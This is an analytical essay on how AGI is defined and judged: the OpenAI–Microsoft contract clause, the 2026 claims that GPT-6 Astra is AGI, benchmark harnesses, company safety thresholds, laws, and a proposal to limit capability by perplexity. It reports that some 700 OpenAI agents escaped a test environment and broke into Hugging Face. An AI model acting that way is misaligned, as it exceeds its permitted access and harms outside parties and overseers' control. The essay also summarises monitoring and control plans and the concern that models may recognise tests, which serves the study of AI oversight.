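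By a rough estimate, the panel's verdict could have been worth tens of billions of dollars. If the panel had verified AGI when OpenAI still expected to pay Microsoft $60 billion, OpenAI would have kept that money. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI might then have gained around $16 billion in value, leaving Microsoft about $44 billion worse off. It would have been hard to find experts whom both companies trusted with a decision of that size.

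### Would a graded scale have helped?

OpenAI stood to gain from a loose reading of AGI and Microsoft from a strict one. A scale with several levels would not have removed this conflict, because the contract would still have needed to name the level at which Microsoft's rights ended.

If the contract had used OpenAI's own five stages, much would have depended on which stage it named. The Decoder equated the Charter's definition of AGI with stage 5, doing the work of an organisation. If the contract had named stage 3 instead, Microsoft would have had to consider the legal consequences as soon as Altman linked Operator to that stage in January 2025. Using DeepMind's levels would have led to a similar dispute, since the Charter's definition could belong at level 2 or level 4.

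The companies could have reduced OpenAI's 20% payment in steps, for example by five percentage points at each of four levels. On annual revenue of $100 billion, each level would then have been worth $5 billion a year, compared with $20 billion for a single threshold. The companies would have had less reason to fight over any one level, but there would have been four levels to dispute instead of one threshold.

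A share-price target is much easier to check than the arrival of AGI because it doesn't require a panel's judgment. In the October 2025 restructuring, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received the right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

This one contract is not enough to conclude that a workable AGI clause is impossible to write. OpenAI never declared AGI under it, so no panel or court had to interpret the definition, and the panel might have done so well. The companies were also bargaining over shares and cloud computing, and OpenAI had other reasons to want new terms. Reuters reports that the April deal made room for partnerships with Amazon and Google, and that the cap could help OpenAI attract investors before a public offering. Outsiders can't tell how much the vagueness of "AGI"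 contributed to the decision.

Fixed dates removed the dispute, but the clause's original purpose, to keep AGI out of a commercial licence, was lost. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 whether or not OpenAI builds AGI, so it would cover AGI built in 2029. After 2032 the licence expires, even for models that nobody would call AGI.

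## The claims that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, September to November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about four months after OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying their payments to AGI. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the "AGI era" had begun. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither offered a test that Astra had passed, and supporters and critics later drew opposite conclusions from largely the same results.

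### What Brockman, Huang and OpenAI said

News reports differ on whether OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that AGI had arrived gradually, rather than in the single moment he had once predicted, and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI.

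Greg Brockman's bluntest remark, "For me personally, I do think we're there", appears in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Some later accounts credit it to an interview he gave before the launch, but it is not in the published transcript, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. In that interview, he said he thought the AGI era had begun, but that the model that crossed most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

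A reporter asked at the briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI's official account did not use the term, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra the most intelligent model in the world and listed benchmark scores.

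OpenAI's president gave a personal opinion, and the company made no formal claim. The distinction is thin, since he spoke at the company's own press briefing and ended by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. But headlines saying that OpenAI had declared AGI overstated what he said. Information Age reports that Altman had already called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Altman thought AGI was "sort of" here, or close, and that declaring it would not matter.

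Huang made the claim without qualification, but he had said much the same in March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI might be able to start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Fortune (2026), adding that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. By that definition, AGI had been achieved at least five months before Astra came out. Huang's September post gave no definition, so readers could not tell whether he had adopted a stricter one or was repeating his earlier claim.

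Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim that Astra is AGI. TNW notes that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and supplied the more than 100,000 chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. In his post, Huang promised 400,000 more. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre, who had called its Texas site "the birthplace of AGI". These interests are a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though they don't make the claim false.

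### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The most widely quoted evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 abstract, turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it counts the actions a player takes as well as the levels completed.

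ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts.

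| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort without it. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without it. The six scores with the adapter are so close together that the highest, 99.9%, may be partly luck, but any of the six would have been remarkable.

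The right harness depends on the question, and the Standard harness is fairer for comparing models. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with it, and many news outlets compared that figure with Astra's 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the proper comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, and admits that TNW had made the same mistake. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

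The adapter is the better guide to what a customer could get Astra to do, because developers can use the same features. DeepMind's researchers would probably agree, since they prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra got less than two-thirds of the maximum score with that harness.

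A good harness may also raise other models' scores, as it did Astra's. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims that its product raised the ARC-AGI-3 score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is the vendor's own figure and deserves some caution. If it is right, a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not distinguish Astra from Claude Opus 5, an earlier model whose release prompted no comparable announcement.

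The comparison with people is more impressive than the score. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize set the baseline by testing members of the public, and its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives their number as 458. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up did not make the baseline easier to beat.

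Astra's score of 96% does not mean that it outperformed 96% of players. A system that used one action fewer than the median player on almost every level would also score 96%, while outperforming only slightly more than half of the players. Astra's lead was wider than that, but the published average doesn't show what share of people it beat.

When ARC Prize launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this about Astra, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and definite endings. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that the evidence was still lacking.

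### Results that point the other way

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, found much less improvement. On its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The company soon replaced that version of the index with a harder one, but it had scored both OpenAI models on the same version.

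GDPval-AA v2, a set of realistic workplace tasks from 44 occupations, is the test most directly relevant to the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which refers to "economically valuable work". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked significantly lower on it than Sol had. Astra also did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. These rankings compare models with one another, so they don't show that Astra is worse than human workers. But if Astra had crossed the Charter's threshold and Sol had not, one would expect Astra to be better at ordinary paid work.

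Some of OpenAI's published figures changed around the launch. A draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the final post gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists both scores, at different reasoning settings. Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it invents facts, went from 4.2% to 2% within hours and then back to 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected OpenAI of rerunning tests until the numbers improved, while Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift just before a launch.

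Artificial Analysis put Astra's hallucination rate at 51% on its own knowledge test, down from 92% for Sol. The two tests use different questions, so both figures could be accurate. Someone deciding whether to trust Astra's answers still needs to know which test's questions are more like their own.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* on 10 September 2026. The paper compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since 1950, and starts from the position that no such test is generally accepted. The tests include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (whether a system can create something its designers cannot explain from its design), the Nilsson Employment Test, DeepMind's levels and METR's time horizons.

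The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Astra is presumably no worse at conversation than its predecessors, so it is reasonable to infer its performance in the imitation game from theirs. The inference is weaker for the Lovelace Test, which measures originality and so depends on what a particular system has produced. The Society also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

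In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The Society points out that an achievement by one system is not evidence about another, even when the same company owns both. Having one model that is excellent at mathematics and another that is excellent at office work does not give a company a general system.

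The comparison also covers ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They specified that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Some resemble Marcus's earlier tests, such as following the plot of a new film. Others are far harder, including writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery.

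A system that failed only those last three would score seven and miss the pass mark, as would nearly every person who has ever lived. Forrester therefore objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The objection is sound if the ten tasks are meant to define AGI, but Marcus and Brundage's wording implies only that a score of eight would be strong evidence that a system is general, not that a score of seven would be evidence against it.

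### Is Astra a "Competent AGI"?

On DeepMind's 2023 matrix, a Competent AGI does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. Most of Astra's published results don't include scores for skilled adults, so they can't show whether it meets that standard. Astra completed 57.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software engineering and system administration. Astra's score would be Superhuman if the best engineers completed 50% of the tasks, but below Competent if the median engineer completed 70%.

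Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and people scored 72.4% on the original OSWorld, but these scores are not directly comparable because the new version may be harder or easier than the old one.

ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, and it tests the learning of new skills, an ability DeepMind's researchers wanted any general system to have. The people in the sample were not skilled players, but the games were new to everyone, so there were no skilled players to test. There is therefore good evidence that Astra, with the adapter, performs at least at the Competent level on this kind of task. Its score of about 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, probably puts it well above the median mathematician too.

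The evidence is much thinner for social reasoning, remembering things over weeks, and knowing when to ask for help. Forrester notes that Astra lost what it had learned in the ARC games when each run ended. The poor results on customer support and long documents suggest weaknesses in everyday office tasks, but again there is no human score for judging how serious they are.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is very likely right, but a few such failures would not disqualify Astra from the Competent level, which requires only "most" tasks.

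No official rating of Astra exists because DeepMind's levels still have no benchmarks and nobody has the job of applying them. If DeepMind rated Astra itself, it would be judging a competitor's product. A fair guess is that Astra is Competent if "most" means slightly more than half of the tasks that people do at a computer, but nobody has shown that it is Competent on nine tasks in ten.

### Here, almost here or not here

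Forrester was among those who agreed that AGI had arrived, but by its own standard, written in August 2025. The first stage of that standard, "competent AGI", shares the word "competent" with DeepMind's second level but requires much less. The system has to work effectively in one domain under close supervision, carry out related tasks over several days, and notice gaps in its own knowledge. Forrester judged that Astra clearly passes on building its own tools, barely passes on learning, and is weak at collaboration.

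Forrester published its criteria a year in advance, which protects it from suspicion of choosing them to fit Astra. But its general definition of AGI requires a system to pursue goals "across domains", so it is hard to see how a system that works in a single domain under close supervision could represent a stage of AGI. Such a system would count as narrow in DeepMind's matrix.

After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor who uses the phrase "jagged AGI", judged it to be "almost" AGI. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. He acknowledged that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

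Mollick's experiments show what he meant by "almost". Fable turned a small USB keyboard into a games console on its first attempt, without public instructions. It also wrote a paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company, and Mollick thought the design was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to register its methods publicly before starting, but it did not.

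When he asked Fable for a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless. Fable fixed such faults within minutes once he pointed them out, but it detected none of them itself. Failing to detect its own faults is a metacognitive weakness, and DeepMind's definition of a general system includes metacognitive tasks. It also means the system needs more supervision, since an employer has to pay someone to check its work.

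Marcus rejected the claim that AGI had arrived. According to Forrester, he replied hours after Huang's post that it contained "no evidence and no definitions". Before Astra, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. Mollick's experiments partly address this objection, because nobody could have trained Fable in advance on his keyboard or his literature course. But they are one person's impressions of a handful of tasks, without a human control group.

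Other sceptics hold Astra to a higher standard than human performance. Musser reports that Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it does only things he could do himself, but faster. Goertzel takes this as a sign that it lacks a creative spark. But he is an accomplished researcher, and a machine that could do everything he does would satisfy most definitions of AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. His objection concerns how Astra acquired its abilities, which is central to Chollet's definition but excluded from DeepMind's by its first principle.

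### A framework for judging such claims

Aguilera Briones published a framework in June 2026 for working out why such disputes don't end. He scores each definition of AGI by how well it could settle a public dispute, not by whether it captures the true nature of intelligence. He gives it a low, partial or high score on each of five criteria and refuses to add the scores up.

| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Explicit about autonomy | Clear comparison group | Stable over time |
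|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at some chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency, tested by ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

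DeepMind's levels do well on breadth and autonomy because they grade both explicitly. They lose marks because they lack benchmarks, their percentiles need more detail, and no procedure governs how DeepMind may revise the levels. A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who profits from the verdict and who certifies it.

Aguilera Briones applied the framework to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the first definition in the table could confirm it. The claim uses Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with a well-educated adult but omits their requirement that a system match that adult across all ten abilities. Brockman and Huang didn't name a comparison group, so their statements are harder to assess.

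Aguilera Briones's evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on the previous version of ARC-AGI scored 24%. Astra's results would change that part of the analysis, and they also cast doubt on one of his scores. He rates Chollet's definition highly for testability because it comes with a concrete benchmark. But when a system scored 99.9% on the current version, the foundation that runs the benchmark said this didn't settle whether the system was AGI. ARC-AGI can show that a system falls short of AGI but can't confirm that it has reached it, a limitation shared by DeepMind's proposed testing rule. "Partial" therefore seems a more accurate rating for testability. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself and says that independent raters still need to check it.

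### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a company's declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently, because it would not coincide with a sudden change in AI's effects.

The market did not react much to the claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and Roytburg (2026) tried to explain why in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Siegler predicted that nothing would change overnight, and remarked that his computer still could not get his mother home from the airport. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a point that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

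This was not a clean test, though, because if Astra isn't AGI, the market's calm shows only that investors ignored a false claim. A gradual change can also be a large one. Electric light spread gradually, but a factory owner who waited for a single day of transition before adopting it would have gone out of business.

A better reply is that particular jobs have thresholds. If AI can do nine of a job's ten steps, the employer still needs a person. Once AI can do the tenth, the employer may not, so the last step can matter more than the first nine. Jobs would reach this discontinuity at different times, and a tax office and a hospital could be years apart. The reply therefore supports watching for specific thresholds rather than a single one called AGI, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want.

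The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that vagueness grows as one nears a vague boundary. In 2018 it hardly mattered whether AGI meant outperforming the average worker or the best one, because no system came near either standard. By late 2026 the same model met some definitions of AGI and not others. Such disagreement would be expected if AI had entered the region that the definitions cover, but it is only weak evidence of this, since people were already arguing over whether the chatbots of 2023 were AGI.

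### Whether AGI is a good goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. A shared label can hide disagreement about what to build and make choices about values look like technical ones. After Astra's launch, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made a similar complaint about the Charter, telling Information Age that defining AGI by economically valuable work favours productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgement.

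OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that generality is useful partly because nobody can list every use in advance. Brockman told Stratechery that AI systems used to need a custom connector for each program, and that many programs offered no way to write one. A model that can read a screen and use a keyboard and mouse can operate nearly all of them. Researchers who had aimed only at particular uses, such as booking tickets or filling in tax forms, might have gone on writing connectors.

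This is a good argument for building systems that can do many things, but not for making human performance at most cognitive tasks the target. A laboratory could try to build a model that operates any program without trying to match people at friendship or persuasion, and might reasonably prefer to. DeepMind's researchers had suggested that the order in which a system gains abilities matters for safety. A laboratory that aims at "most tasks" has no particular reason to consider that order, because any new ability brings it closer to the goal.

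## Capability thresholds in safety policies and law, 2023 to December 2026

Company safety policies mostly require extra safeguards when a model could help someone do a particular kind of serious harm, and laws on advanced AI mostly require them when training used more than a set amount of computation. They use these triggers because decisions about safeguards can't wait for researchers to agree on whether a system is AGI. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a shared limit on general ability itself.

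### One danger in three safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels originally described models, but from October 2024 they described sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed.

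OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, and its 2025 revision has two capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, has "critical capability levels", at which a model without further safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

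All three policies cover biological and chemical weapons. The table paraphrases OpenAI's and DeepMind's 2025 thresholds and Anthropic's 2026 ones, called CB-1 and CB-2.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | CB-2: significantly helps expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
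| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add harm on a severe scale | None |

Most of these conditions concern the difference a model makes to a person, which safety researchers call uplift. Suppose 10 of 100 biology graduates complete a laboratory procedure using ordinary reference materials, while 18 of another 100 complete it with a model's help. The second group's success rate is eight percentage points higher, or 80% higher in relative terms, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. None of the three policies gives a number for "significantly" or "meaningful". However, OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, so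 the threshold doesn't rise as ordinary software improves.

### How Astra became a "Critical" model

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

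The framework next calls for automated tests that can be run often, followed by deeper investigations, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the ability. Testers should estimate what a determined attacker could get from the model, so they shouldn't treat a refusal to help as an inability to help. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide what to do.

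The definition leaves those reviewers a lot of discretion. If a model broke into three of ten hardened systems in a test, a power company would probably consider three enough, but someone else could reasonably say it is not "many".

By August 2026, OpenAI also had evidence from outside its tests. In July, it disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The break-in made a low rating for OpenAI's next model harder to defend, although one break-in does not show that a model could attack many critical systems.

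Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level, and that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as the first model at that level.

A company that follows the precautionary approach treats a dangerous model as over the threshold until it can show otherwise. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied its third set of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. DeepMind's proposed tests for AGI reverse this burden of proof, so that a system lacks a level until it has passed most of a long list of tasks. Each rule suits its purpose, because wrongly denying that a system is AGI does little harm, while people might be hurt if a company wrongly denies that its model can break into a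 hospital's computers.

The last step is to apply safeguards, which a High model needs before release and a Critical model also needs during development, because it could do damage inside the company or after a theft. When OpenAI published the 2025 framework, it had not worked out what safeguards would be adequate for Critical cyber capability, and wrote that it would halt further development until it had. Astra went on sale two days after its designation, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

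OpenAI therefore wrote the definition, rated its own model and judged the safeguards. It still gave its flagship an inconvenient rating, which is some evidence of good faith. But a customer or a government can't tell from the rating how close the decision was, or whether another company would have made the same one.

### Danger in one domain and general ability

A threshold for one kind of danger is a poor measure of how general a system is. A program that only designed viruses might give an expert all the help described in the higher biological thresholds, although DeepMind's matrix would class it as narrow. An assistant that matched the median worker at most office jobs might reach none of the thresholds.

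Separate thresholds for each danger let a company match its safeguards to that danger. If a model raises concern only in biology, the company can filter biology questions and leave other uses unrestricted. The weakness is that somebody has to think of each danger in advance. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its framework, and a few months later DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own, although both companies had largely the same research available.

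The thresholds for AI research come closest to measuring general ability, because research draws on many skills. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes the condition that progress equivalent to a new generation of models takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is easier to check than "many hardened systems", though people could still disagree about what counts as a generation.

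The safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, is based on general ability. The paper sets out how to make an "Exceptional AGI" safe, which is its new name for level 4 of the matrix (99th percentile of skilled adults). It concentrates on the dangers of people misusing the system and of the system knowingly acting against its developers' intentions.

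Shah and colleagues would counter misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, restricting who can reach its most dangerous abilities, and protecting it from theft. They want two defences against a misaligned system. The first is better training, with AI systems helping people judge work too complicated for people to check alone. The second is for the company to treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does, in case the training has failed.

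Much of the plan depends on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, the assumption that AI won't make a large jump in ability without a large increase in computing power or research effort. If that holds, developers can try safeguards on a slightly weaker system and learn something about how they will work on the next one. If a small change to training could turn a Competent system into an Exceptional one, the first real test of the safeguards would be on a model that could defeat them.

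The paper uses the level as a planning target and doesn't require anyone to certify that an Exceptional AGI exists. A company can monitor its agents in the same way whether they are at the 80th percentile or the 99th. The missing task list is a serious problem for anyone who wants to declare that a level has been reached, but it matters much less for planning.

### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses criteria similar to DeepMind's pairing of generality and performance. It defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't specify a performance percentile or a number of tasks. In 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rough test: a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language,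 or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, regardless of how much computation its training took.

The act imposes further duties on models with "systemic risk", those whose capabilities match or exceed the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For ordinary language models, engineers estimate the total as

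6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ and is over it, although users might not notice any difference between the two.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act set the line ten times higher.

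| Law | Model | Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | Any size | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California, in force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days |
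| New York, as amended, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |

Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. That is above the European threshold and below both American ones.

Legislators had good reasons to base thresholds on the number of operations used in training. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, so it knows its duties in advance, and the count doesn't depend on which tests are chosen or who took them. It also spares small firms, which can't afford to train models above the threshold. A drink-driving limit works similarly. A fixed blood-alcohol level is easier to enforce than a judgment of how impaired each driver is, and most people accept that a few drivers just over the limit could have got home safely.

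The European act's preamble describes training computation as an approximation of capability, and the approximation gets worse over time. Better methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, and a good harness can add a great deal of capability after training. The act allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it, and by letting a developer above it argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In those cases, officials have to judge capability directly.

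California's law also lets large developers choose their own capability thresholds. Each must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and kept a separate scaling policy. He fears that a company that cared only about compliance could satisfy the law with an unhelpful document.

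### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

Federal documents in the United States use terms such as AGI more freely, but attach very few legal consequences to them. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 created an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI. Officials use the term for planning, and companies acquire no legal duty when a system reaches AGI.

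On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". For now the new term has the same meaning as the old one in federal law, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The statutory definition, as reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" towards objectives set by people. It sets no minimum level of ability, so the new term probably covers spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to send him a proposed definition. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statute.

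The same day, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Its commitments, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models", and none depends on a definition of superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. The document appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could both comply while measuring different things.

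A ban would need a far more exact definition. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, which Casar described as AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Read literally, that test is hard to apply in time, because the strongest evidence that people can't control a system comes only after they have failed to control it.

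### OpenAI's proposal to limit general ability

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. He argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should not pass a first limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of sufficient progress was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of misbehaviour.

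Pachocki's case for a general limit addresses the main weakness of separate danger thresholds. He writes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear as models improved, and that developers may not be testing for the next ones. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, which would make reassuring results less trustworthy. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in training methods as soon as 2027, while progress in monitoring lags behind.

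Eight days later, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Society could relax these limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also want proof of adequate safeguards before a company passes each threshold. They argue that the rules must be shared because caution is expensive for a company that acts alone, as OpenAI found when it paused work on its most capable models in September.

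Both posts propose measuring general ability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the *n* tokens that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

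Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is zero for a perfect predictor. It measures this after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which models learn to predict text.

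| Log-perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model that OpenAI set to work on open problems | "Groundbreaking results" in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | A range he expects models to reach | Further abilities, as yet unknown |

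The last row is a prediction. Exame stresses that Pachocki did not propose it as the ceiling.

### Perplexity as a level marker

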